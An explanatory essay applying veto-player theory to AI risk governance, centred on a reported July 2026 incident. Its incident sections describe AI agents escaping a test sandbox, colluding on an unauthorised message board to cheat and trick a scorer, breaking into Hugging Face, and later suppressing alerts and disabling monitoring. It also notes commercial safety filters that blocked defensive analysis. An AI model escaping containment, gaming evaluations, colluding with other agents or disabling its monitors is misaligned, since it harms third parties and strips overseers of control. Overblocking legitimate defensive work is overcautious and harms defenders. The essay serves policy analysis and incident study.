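# How many veto points can AI risk governance afford when incidents move fast?

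## What are veto points, and what does it mean to afford them?

A veto point is a place in a decision process where someone can block action. Most governments have many of them. A bill may need a majority in two chambers and then a president's signature, and a refusal at any stage leaves the old law in force. Political scientists began to compare veto points systematically around 1990, mostly to explain why some countries pass reforms that others attempt for decades without success.

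AI risk governance, the laws and procedures governments use to try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, also has veto points, but it may have much less time to get through them. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm or nearly does. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes one from July 2026, when AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an incident runs its course in a day or two, a procedure that needs five signatures offers five chances to catch a mistaken order, but each signature could also delay the response by an afternoon.

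A government can afford a veto point when the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the delay it causes. The harm from delay depends on how fast the problem grows, so a check that does almost no harm in ordinary lawmaking can be ruinous during an incident.

### Players and points

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines veto players as the individual or collective decision-makers who must agree before the status quo can change. The status quo is the policy, along with its results, that stays in place if they don't agree on a change. In Tsebelis's example of ordinary legislation, Greece has one veto player because a vote of the Parliament is enough to change a law. The United States has three because the House, the Senate and the President must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the President.

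When a bill to lower the speed limit for lorries goes through the US Congress, the Senate is a veto player and its final vote is a veto point. The earlier vote to end debate is also a veto point. It requires three-fifths of the senators, so a minority of just over two-fifths can stop the bill. A hauliers' association that opposes the bill is neither a player nor a point because it has no vote at any stage, but it can look for the stage where it has to persuade the fewest people and lobby there.

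Immergut (1990), in *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, studied this kind of search. Immergut treated lawmaking as a series of decisions in different arenas and asked where opponents could block a law, using the fight over national health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. Elite private doctors objected in all three countries. The Swedish doctors lost the most, even though they were strong by the usual measures of lobbying power, because they were scarce (1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959, against 710 in Switzerland) and well over 90% of them belonged to a single association. Sweden's government had secure majorities in both houses, so opponents could not stop a cabinet decision from becoming law. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already approved, and by 1970 Swiss politicians had still not managed to enact national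 health insurance. The sample is small, with three countries and one policy area, but the doctors wanted much the same thing in each country, so institutions are the most likely reason that they got it in one and not in another.

Immergut (2010), in *Political Institutions*, found the terms "veto points" and "veto players" close in meaning, describing veto points as institutional veto players "seen from a different angle". A veto point blocks a policy only when opponents use it.

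A veto also applies only within a particular procedure, so changing the procedure can remove it. Tsebelis recounts that when a right-wing majority in France tried to legislate by government ordinance, President Mitterrand refused to sign, so the majority reintroduced the same texts as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. It therefore makes little sense to count a country's vetoes without specifying the procedure, since a state that requires three consents to pass a law may let one official ground an aircraft.

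The number matters because, as Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players*, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players or their views are further apart. Both shrink the winset (the policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo) and enlarge the core (the policies that, once in place, nobody can replace because at least one veto player objects to any change).

### Consultation, delay, veto and review

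People often say "veto" when they mean something weaker. Suppose a minister may order a company to shut down an AI system, but must by law first consult the ministers for defence and trade. Both object, the minister signs anyway, and the order is valid. Only the minister who signed was a veto player, because the other two could object to the order but not block it.

Consultation is a duty to hear someone before deciding, without giving them the power to block. Small changes to the colleagues' rights produce quite different procedures:

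| What the law gives a colleague | What happens if the colleague objects | Time added before the order takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The minister may sign anyway | As long as it takes to hear the objection |
| A right to delay | The minister waits out a fixed period, then may sign | The fixed period |
| A veto | The order fails unless the colleague relents | No limit |
| After-the-fact review | The order takes effect, and the colleague may cancel it later | None |

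After-the-fact review usually belongs to a court or a legislature rather than a colleague, but the timing works the same way.

In practice the categories overlap, especially when deadlines are short. A right to delay action for 72 hours amounts to a veto if the system does its damage in 24. Consultation without a time limit gives an unintended veto to any colleague who doesn't respond, which is a good reason to write a limit into the law and treat silence as no objection. A court that can suspend an order within the hour has practically the same power as one that must approve it beforehand. Politics can also create vetoes that the law doesn't. Tsebelis counts the parties in a coalition government as veto players, because the government depends on their agreement. If the trade minister leads a party that can bring down the cabinet, a duty to consult the minister is effectively a duty to obtain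 the minister's consent.

France, as described in *Political Arenas* (Immergut 1990), clearly shows the legal difference between objecting and holding a veto. In October 1945, days before an election, the executive created the French social security system by ordinance, while parliament was only consultative. After the 1958 constitution again freed the executive from parliamentary approval, de Gaulle's government reorganised the hospitals and imposed controls on doctors' fees by decree or ordinance, with no parliamentary discussion. Doctors fought back, but the Constitutional Council upheld the hospital reform in January 1960. Absolute majorities in both chambers then put forward bills to rewrite the rules on doctors and the insurance funds, but they had no veto, and the executive refused to reconsider. Whether that was decisive government or an abuse depends a good deal on what one thinks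 of the reforms.

### When a seat at the table is a veto

In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, researchers and civil society make rules together. Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, points to AI councils in Japan and South Korea that bring together officials, technical experts and industry representatives. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further by proposing a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

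An extra participant adds a veto only under certain conditions, most obviously a rule of consensus, though critics tend to assume it always does. For years, the European Community's Council of Ministers decided unanimously by custom, so every government was a veto player. The Single European Act, signed in the mid-1980s, brought in qualified majority voting. The same governments kept their seats but lost their individual vetoes, and Tsebelis credits the change with hundreds of pieces of legislation and a single market within five years. Governments willing to sign such an act presumably wanted more legislation anyway, so the voting rule may not have been the only cause.

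Participants can also gain a veto by withholding something essential. In 1946 a French party proposed to extend old-age insurance to the self-employed, who threatened to stop paying their social security contributions. Although they had no formal power over the bill, the party withdrew it, and according to Immergut a patchwork of special schemes took its place. The French doctors' association had a similar hold over fees. The system relied on local agreements, which the association refused to negotiate or withdrew from soon after signing, so patients went without the 80% reimbursement that the law guaranteed. The government ended this hold in 1960 by letting doctors sign agreements individually. Immergut also notes that doctors never won a political victory by going on strike, which suggests that even an important group gains a veto only when others cannot work around its refusal.

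For AI, technical access may matter most. If only the developer's engineers can shut a system down, the developer has a veto over every stop order, regardless of the statute. Some American proposals address this problem directly. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists a bill that would require the biggest developers to maintain an off switch for their most capable systems. It also lists an expert report, commissioned by California's governor, whose proposals would make companies prove that the switch works and let the state order a dangerous model shut down.

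### Stop orders, temporary rules and permanent laws

How many vetoes a government can afford depends on what it is deciding, and the time available varies enormously.

A stop order is a binding instruction to suspend, restrict or shut down an AI system. It has to arrive within hours or days to be of much use. A missed stop is a failure to stop a dangerous system, and a wrongful stop is an order to stop a system that was not dangerous. Adding vetoes makes wrongful stops rarer and missed stops more common.

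A temporary rule takes weeks to months. It might require all developers to run a certain test, or restrict a certain use, while legislators decide on permanent rules. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which Kornbluh also describes, has roughly this timescale. It gives federal agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, although the standards could last much longer.

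A permanent law takes years to pass, and it is the hardest of the three to undo because the vetoes that slowed its passage can also block its repeal. A mistaken stop order can end the next morning, though the company and its customers may already have lost a lot of money.

Governments have several ways to act with fewer consents at the outset. An emergency power lets a government act without the usual approvals, but only when a stated condition is met. Through delegation, a legislature gives an executive body or regulator the authority to make decisions. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so consent skipped at the outset is needed later for the law or power to continue. Kornbluh favours default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline. These rules keep the existing approvals but change the status quo, so that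 regulation takes effect if everyone stalls.

### What vetoes protect and what they cost

The case for vetoes is that a second decision-maker may spot an error that the first one missed, and can refuse to go along with an official who wants to punish a political enemy or a regulator that has come to serve the companies it oversees (known as capture). Vetoes can also make a government's promises easier to trust. Tsebelis notes that economists tend to want a political system that can credibly commit not to change the rules, while political scientists tend to want one that can adapt. Suppose a government promises AI companies that it will not use their incident reports against them in court. If one minister can revoke the promise next month, a sensible company will report as little as possible. If three separate parties must consent to revoking it, companies have more reason to rely on it.

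Veto points also cause delay and deadlock, and they protect against capture less than they seem to. A lobby can put pressure on the same veto point that lets an honest official refuse. The Swiss doctors needed a veto point to win, and the Swedish doctors lost without one. A check like an upper house mostly protects whoever holds it. Immergut observes that upper houses historically drew on different property qualifications or constituencies so that their members could restrain the lower house.

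For Tsebelis, whether policy stability is good or bad depends on whether one likes the status quo. In AI governance, the same official's veto can therefore be a safeguard or a hazard, depending on what the law allows by default. If companies may run a system until someone stops it, the status quo is a running system, and each additional veto over stop orders favours the developer. If the law forbids release until regulators approve, the system stays off by default, and each additional veto over approval favours caution.

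### Are democracies too slow for AI?

Some strategists speak of a "democracy speed gap". Enow describes the worry that an authoritarian government can order AI into use across the state without parliamentary debate, public consultation or judicial review. In Enow's example, China could decide on a Monday to put a new model into its surveillance apparatus and have it running nationwide by Friday. Democracies take months or years over the same step. In January 2026 the Pentagon, apparently feeling this pressure, required deployment of the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* makes a related argument about AI development, citing the United Arab Emirates and China as states that can use their power to drive innovation.

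These arguments are about building and deploying AI, and a state could do that quickly but still be bad at stopping it. Kornbluh's complaint is more relevant because it concerns control. Kornbluh says that American regulation by expert agencies already suffered from industry capture and "sclerotic process" before AI made speed urgent.

Enow replies that autocratic speed has hidden drawbacks. China's COVID-tracking apps produced false positives that trapped millions of people in lockdowns, and such failures compound when there is no independent way to challenge the results. This is only one example, and democracies also made mistakes in the pandemic. There is better evidence on whether autocracies are fast at all. Rory Truex, a political scientist at Princeton, assembled data on Chinese lawmaking. According to the abstract in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight* (2018), 48% of laws are not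 passed within the period set in legislative plans, and about 12% take more than ten years to pass. Truex links these outcomes to divisions within the ruling coalition and to surges of public attention. In Tsebelis's terms, factions inside the leadership may hold vetoes that no constitution lists.

China's record on AI fits this pattern fairly well. According to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), the government drafted, heavily revised and put into force rules on generative AI by 15 August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, but had only announced its intention to write a full AI law. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) found that the full law had not moved up the list of priorities. A year later, the cabinet was still planning to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports.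 Some of the delay may be deliberate. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two Chinese legal scholars defend regulating sector by sector first and writing the general law once conditions allow.

The speed gap looks doubtful for permanent law, where China also seems to be slow, and more plausible for rules that a ministry can issue alone. There is less evidence about stop orders. A government that courts cannot block could probably shut down a dangerous system within hours, provided that a subordinate had dared to report the danger.

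## How fast do AI incidents move, and who can stop one now?

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took about three days to get from the public internet into the company's servers, and they spent roughly two and a half days inside. OpenAI, which was running them, began to stop them eleven days after they reached the internet. California filed its lawsuit about four months after that. Vetoes caused very little of the early delay, because most of it passed before anyone who could stop the agents understood what they were doing.

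### The July 2026 incident step by step

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed environment to keep them off the internet. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out through a flaw in software that the environment depended on.

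*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the exercises. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how ExploitGym scored answers so that they could trick the scorer. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

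The table gives the days between the main steps and the parties whose agreement each step took.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since previous step | Whose agreement it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet | – | Nobody's |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers | 3 | Nobody's |
| 13 July | Agents take their last known action inside Hugging Face | 2 | Hugging Face's, to shut them out |
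| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 | Hugging Face's |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert and begins stopping the test runs | 3 | OpenAI's |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the tests | 1 | OpenAI's |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role | 1 | OpenAI's |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 4 | OpenAI's |
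| 1 August | News breaks of talks between the European Commission and the companies | 7 | The Commission's and each company's |
| 14 October | News breaks of the Commission's formal requests for information | 74 | The Commission's |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 33 | The attorney general's to sue, a judge's to order any change |
| 4 December | News breaks that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | 18 | The Commission's |

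The dates of events inside OpenAI come from the company's own account. METR (2026) says that three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated or responded. The middle of the timeline is better corroborated, because Hugging Face separately reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the last of which also falls on 13 July.

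The European Commission first held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, which were under way by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic was involved because its model Claude had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, had requested information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*,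 relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

California responded differently, by suing OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His lawsuit argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

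Four months is not slow for a lawsuit about past conduct. Nobody needed an emergency order by November because OpenAI had shut down the main model in July.

### Noticing took longer than deciding

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had shut the agents out and told the police, but it didn't know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to check whether the attack had affected its data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI named its own models as the attackers five days after the disclosure.

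Removing every veto point in government would not have reduced the harm from the attack on Hugging Face. Even an official who could shut down any AI system with a single signature could not have known where to send the order until 20 July. By then the attack had been over for a week, and OpenAI had started stopping the runs on 19 July.

Quick decisions did matter inside OpenAI. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials. If stopping the runs had required a second approval that took an afternoon, the agents could have had about twice as long.

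OpenAI also appears to have missed an earlier chance to stop the run. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the research network, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued. There is no sign that a veto prevented a stop. OpenAI now accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

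A week later the agents' activity knocked out the software they had been exploiting. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it with new protections and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July. Requiring a second person to approve the restart would have done little harm, because the tests were already off and waiting would only have delayed an evaluation. A veto over restarting a system can therefore be acceptable even when a veto over stopping it is not.

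Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters inadvertently blocked this defensive work because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open-weight model, which it could download and run on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. Without a substitute ready, other defenders might have been delayed for days by a third party's usage policy.

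### The developer's veto

Hugging Face could block the agents from its own servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off, which in effect made OpenAI a veto player. No government had ordered a shutdown.

It is harder to say how many people inside OpenAI had to agree. In its report, the company promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or terminating activity, isolating systems and approving their return to service, which suggests that some of these rights were unclear in July. A company can accumulate veto points just as a legislature can. A law that lets a minister act alone won't speed up an on-call engineer who needs permission from the head of research to stop an expensive run.

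OpenAI also controlled how much outsiders could learn. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and METR took no payment. But the agreed scope of the inquiry excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. Greenblatt calls OpenAI's openness an excellent precedent, which seems fair, but nothing obliges the next developer to follow it.

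In July the developer's veto did little harm, because OpenAI's staff acted within hours of recognising the problem. On 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work with the wider family of research models, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. The decision was probably easy because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so shutting it down slowed some research but cut off no customers. A company would have much more to lose by stopping a best-selling product that misbehaved, and the July incident doesn't show what a company would do in that case.

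The developer can act within hours, but only if its monitoring detects the problem. Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used within the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), examines what US authorities could do about a system that had escaped its operator's control. It arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

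| Step | Who must act | Legal or institutional obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company using the system | Nobody may be watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection from networks and withdrawal of access rights | The developer and the cloud provider | The step depends on their cooperation |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | The developer | Other companies may run copies that the developer doesn't control |
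| 4. Shutdown of the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator may refuse or be unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled disconnection from networks | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the companies that rent out data-centre space | Many private companies must comply, and the legal powers are untested, unsuitable or both |
| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Officials have no lawful way to do it quickly |

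Private companies control the first four steps. A government can force the fourth by going to court, but it can compel action directly only at the fifth and sixth, where its legal powers are weakest.

Having six possible steps improves the chances of stopping a system, because any one of them may be enough. But each step is less likely to succeed when it needs more participants, since everyone whose cooperation is essential has a veto. The clearest example is disconnecting a facility from every network, which requires action from each company that provides a connection. The step fails if even one company refuses or its legal review takes too long.

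OpenAI's position in July was unusually simple because it had developed the models, was using them itself and ran the test environment. The white paper describes a harder hypothetical case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it in rented data-centre space. The developer, the firm and the data centre's owner are separate companies. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control, so the developer can't turn the model off even though it knows the model best. The hours OpenAI needed on 19 July are therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

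The white paper's main finding is that if the US government concluded tomorrow that it had to stop a system by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". If the companies refused to act, the government's realistic option would be to go to court. Even a lawful order might achieve little, because data centres keep backup power on site, and the paper describes disconnection from the grid as a weak backstop at best.

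Colgan and colleagues limit their argument to the United States and to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify. They accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. That is plausible, but a government that expects to break the law in a crisis still has to settle who would give the order to stop the system and who would obey it.

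They also warn that people may take too long to agree that a system is out of control. Fewer vetoes could shorten that delay. But they criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Cutting the number of signatures on a stop order from three to one would not reduce the number of companies that have to comply with it.

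### Powers to stop a system and duties to report

Most of the rules now in force, or about to be, require information. Only a few could stop a system.

| Law or body | Power or duty | Time limit | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model | None for the Commission | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission may request safety measures, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None for the Commission | Yes, on the EU market |
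| California's public nuisance law | A court may order a company to change its conduct | None | Yes, if a judge agrees |
| California's SB 53 | A developer must report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A developer must report a safety incident | 72 hours | No |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Officials are planning a reporting system for AI companies | 120 days to settle the government's approach | No |

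The EU has the strongest of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Before evaluating a model under Article 92, the AI Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states, but the board has no veto. A provider that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, but it doesn't have to. On paper, then, the Commission needs few consents to act, though no deadline requires it to.

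The powers would have been of little use in July even if they had taken effect earlier. A market recall would not have stopped a prototype that had never been on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model in the attack, was already commercially available, but Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The Act also exempts research. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal testing, but lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A hostile company would have good reason to start a dispute over jurisdiction, which can delay a regulator as effectively as a veto.

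California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the deadline runs from when they discover the incident. OpenAI announced its role two days after the alert of 19 July, within both states' limits. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would not affect a developer that discloses this quickly.

The length of the reporting deadline would have mattered much more if the warning signs of 27 June had counted as an incident. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, eight days before the agents reached the internet again and eleven before they got into Hugging Face. A 15-day limit would have required one by 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But SB 53 probably would not have required a report in June, because its definition of a critical safety incident is based mostly on death, injury or catastrophic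 harm. The definition also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but suspicious activity on a research network doesn't obviously qualify. A lower threshold would bring earlier warnings, but also many reports of insignificant events.

The White House prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach the vice president has praised (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump calls the accord with AI leaders "morally binding". Days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

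Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. One of its vice chairs is to build a system for early warnings from AI companies, and its leaders have said they will not tolerate delayed notification. A phone call from the director of national intelligence may well influence a company more than its legal force suggests, but the company could still refuse, and the accord creates only a moral obligation to comply.

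Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would create a federal AI regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other officials (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

### Fast incidents and fast capability growth

The speed of AI progress and the speed of incident response are separate problems, though people often cite the first as a reason to respond faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model completes half the time. If the trend holds, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

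| Time that passes | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York's reporting limit) | 2% |
| 15 days (California's usual reporting limit) | 10% |
| 120 days (the Super Intelligence Force's window) | 2.1 times |
| 149 days (8 July to 4 December 2026) | 2.6 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | 100 times |

AI capabilities barely change while a company prepares an incident report, but they could change greatly over the two years that a permanent law might need. METR's tasks are largely about software, and a trend measured in months may not last for two years, so the last row is the least certain. But even at half the growth rate, the time horizon would grow tenfold in two years.

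None of this measures how fast an incident unfolds. A 27-hour time horizon, about the highest METR reports for public models on its new, harder tasks, describes work that would take a person 27 hours. The model might finish much sooner. When the horizon doubles, models can manage longer tasks, but attacks don't necessarily take half as long.

Fast incidents would still happen if all AI progress stopped tomorrow. The agents in the July 2026 incident went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, and anyone who kept the same models could run them again. Slow incidents can also happen while capabilities are growing quickly. A model that screens job applicants might discriminate for a year before anyone collects enough data to prove it. Nobody needs to stop it within the hour, but by the time a legislature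 writes a rule for it, employers may be using something quite different.

The two problems also need different remedies. Fast incidents require good monitoring and someone with clear authority to stop a system within hours, while fast capability growth requires rules that officials can revise before they go out of date. A government could let one official shut down any model overnight but still have safety standards written for two-year-old systems, or it could revise its standards every month but have nobody on duty on a Saturday, the day the agents got into Hugging Face.

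## Why do more veto players make policy harder to change?

Giving an official clear authority to stop an AI system usually requires the legislature to pass a law that every veto player accepts. A proposal can pass only if each of them prefers it to the status quo. An extra veto player may block some proposals that the others would accept, but cannot make a proposal pass if any of the others would block it.

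Besides the number of veto players and the distance between their views, Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, considers how united each veto player is. When a veto player is a group, such as a party or a chamber, policy becomes harder to change as its members agree more closely with one another, though under some voting rules the effect reverses.

### A worked example

Suppose three veto players have to decide how much protection the public gets from a certain kind of AI system, on a scale where higher numbers mean more protection and more expense. Each player has an ideal point, the outcome that player likes best, and prefers whichever of two outcomes is nearer to it. The ideal points are 3, 5 and 8, and the current law provides protection of 4.

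The player at 3 would accept anything between 2 and 4, because those outcomes are less than one step away. The player at 5 would accept anything between 4 and 6, and the player at 8 anything between 4 and 12. No outcome falls inside all three ranges, so the winset is empty. It would also be empty for any other law from 3 to 8, the range that makes up the core, because a move in either direction would take the law further from some player's ideal point.

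Then developers release a new kind of system that the law doesn't cover. The law's text stays the same, but the protection it provides falls to 0. The player at 3 would now accept anything between 0 and 6, and the other two would accept all of that and more, so any outcome between 0 and 6 can win. A crisis can therefore make action possible without removing any veto player. Tsebelis considers "default solution" a more appropriate term than "status quo" because the result of doing nothing is what matters.

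A shock makes policy change possible only if it is large enough to push protection outside the core. If protection had fallen only from 4 to 3.5, it would still have been inside the core, and the player at 3 would have preferred 3.5 to 4.

Adding a fourth veto player at 1, who would accept only outcomes between 0 and 2, removes two-thirds of the options. The other three would agree to restore the old protection of 4, but the most they can get is just under 2.

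| Result of doing nothing | Positions of the veto players | Outcomes they would all accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 5, 8 | None |
| 2 | 3, 5, 8 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 0 | 3, 5, 8 | Between 0 and 6 |
| 0 | 3, 5, 6, 8 | Between 0 and 6 |
| 0 | 1, 3, 5, 8 | Between 0 and 2 |
| 0 | 1, 8 | Between 0 and 2 |

### Distance can matter more than number

An extra veto player at 6 changes nothing in the table, because that player would accept everything the player at 3 accepts. Tsebelis uses the term absorption for this: a veto player positioned between others doesn't make policy harder to change. Twenty veto players between 3 and 8 would leave at least as many options as the original three, while two players at 1 and 8 would leave only a third as many.

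Absorption also explains why a legal veto can matter a great deal in one year and hardly at all in another. Mitterrand's refusal to sign ordinances mattered because he opposed the parliamentary majority. When a French president belongs to that majority, Tsebelis treats ordinances and ordinary laws as politically much the same.

The rule doesn't account for delay, which matters when incidents move fast. Suppose a shutdown order needs the consent of three ministers who think alike about AI. In Tsebelis's theory they count as little more than one veto player, because absorbed veto players don't reduce the range of possible decisions. But each minister still has to read the file, and one may be on a plane, so getting consent from all three can delay the order until it is no longer useful.

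Internal agreement matters because most veto players in a legislature are groups. If a chamber votes by simple majority on several issues at once, disagreement among its members makes change easier, since whoever proposes a bill can try to assemble a different majority. Tsebelis measures this disagreement with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority on each side (members on the line count for both sides). If the status quo is at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk and the yolk has radius *r*, every outcome the group could accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. For one person *r* is zero, so a divided chamber can accept some outcomes a little further away than a single person in the same position could. Tsebelis uses this to explain how Congress could make small healthcare changes after President Clinton's ambitious plan failed.

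A supermajority rule makes policy harder to change when legislators' positions are far apart. Suppose five legislators hold positions at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a policy scale, and the current law is at 4. Three of them would accept a move to 5, which is enough under simple majority rule. If four must agree, the law stays at 4. But if all five held positions between 4.6 and 5.4, they would all accept the move, so it would pass under either rule.

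### The advantage of making the offer

The winset contains every outcome that could win. Which one wins depends partly on who has agenda-setting power, the ability to choose the proposal that others must accept or reject. After the shock to 0, the original player at 3 would propose 3 and the player at 5 would propose 5. The player at 8 would propose something just under 6, the most that the player at 3 would tolerate.

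A worse default gives the proposer more freedom. If doing nothing produced 2 instead of 0, the player at 8 could get no more than 4. So an official who drafts an emergency law after a frightening incident may get powers that the same legislators would have refused a month earlier, even though their views of the ideal law haven't changed.

Extra veto players limit this advantage as well as the chance of reform. If the fourth player were at 1, the other three would each propose something just under 2, so it would hardly matter which of them wrote the bill.

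Tsebelis argues that parliaments generally set the agenda in presidential systems and governments set it in parliamentary ones, the opposite of what the names suggest. An American president can ask for an AI law in a speech, but Congress writes the text that the president must sign or veto. Ganghof (2003) notes in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that scholars disagree about how much agenda-setting power presidents have in practice.

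### Why a possible reform can still take years

The theory predicts whether policy can change, not how long the change will take. No new law can pass if the winset is empty, but a large winset doesn't guarantee that one will. Tsebelis acknowledges that the basic framework leaves out impatience. Under that framework, the British House of Lords has no influence on legislation because it can usually delay bills but not veto them. In separate work with Jeannette Money, however, Tsebelis found cases in which the Lords killed a bill by delaying it until an election. Ministers trying to contain an AI incident would have even less time than a government facing an election.

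In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, the economists Alesina and Drazen (1989) explained why people may delay a decision they all want. They asked why governments let debt and inflation grow when everyone knows the policy cannot last. Their model adapts the "war of attrition" from biology, in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

In their model, two groups can each block a plan to repair the public finances. Both would benefit from a repair, but the group that gives in pays more than half of the cost. Each group knows how much it suffers from waiting and doesn't know how much the other suffers. It holds out as long as

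*chance that the other group gives in soon × gain from paying the smaller share > cost of waiting*

Suppose AI developers and the businesses that use their models each have enough allies in a legislature to block a safety law. The law will cost the two groups $100 million in total, and whichever gives in will pay $70 million of it. The other will pay $30 million, so winning saves a group $40 million. If another month without a law costs a group $2 million, it makes sense to wait as long as the chance that the other side gives in that month is above 5%. If a series of accidents raises the monthly cost to $8 million, the chance has to be above 20%, so the group is likely to give in sooner.

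If the bill were split evenly, neither group would gain by outlasting the other, so both would settle immediately. They would do the same if each knew the other's costs, because the weaker group would see that it was going to lose. Delay occurs when the split is uneven and neither group knows which can hold out longer. Waiting is then rational for each group, even though the delay is wasteful for both.

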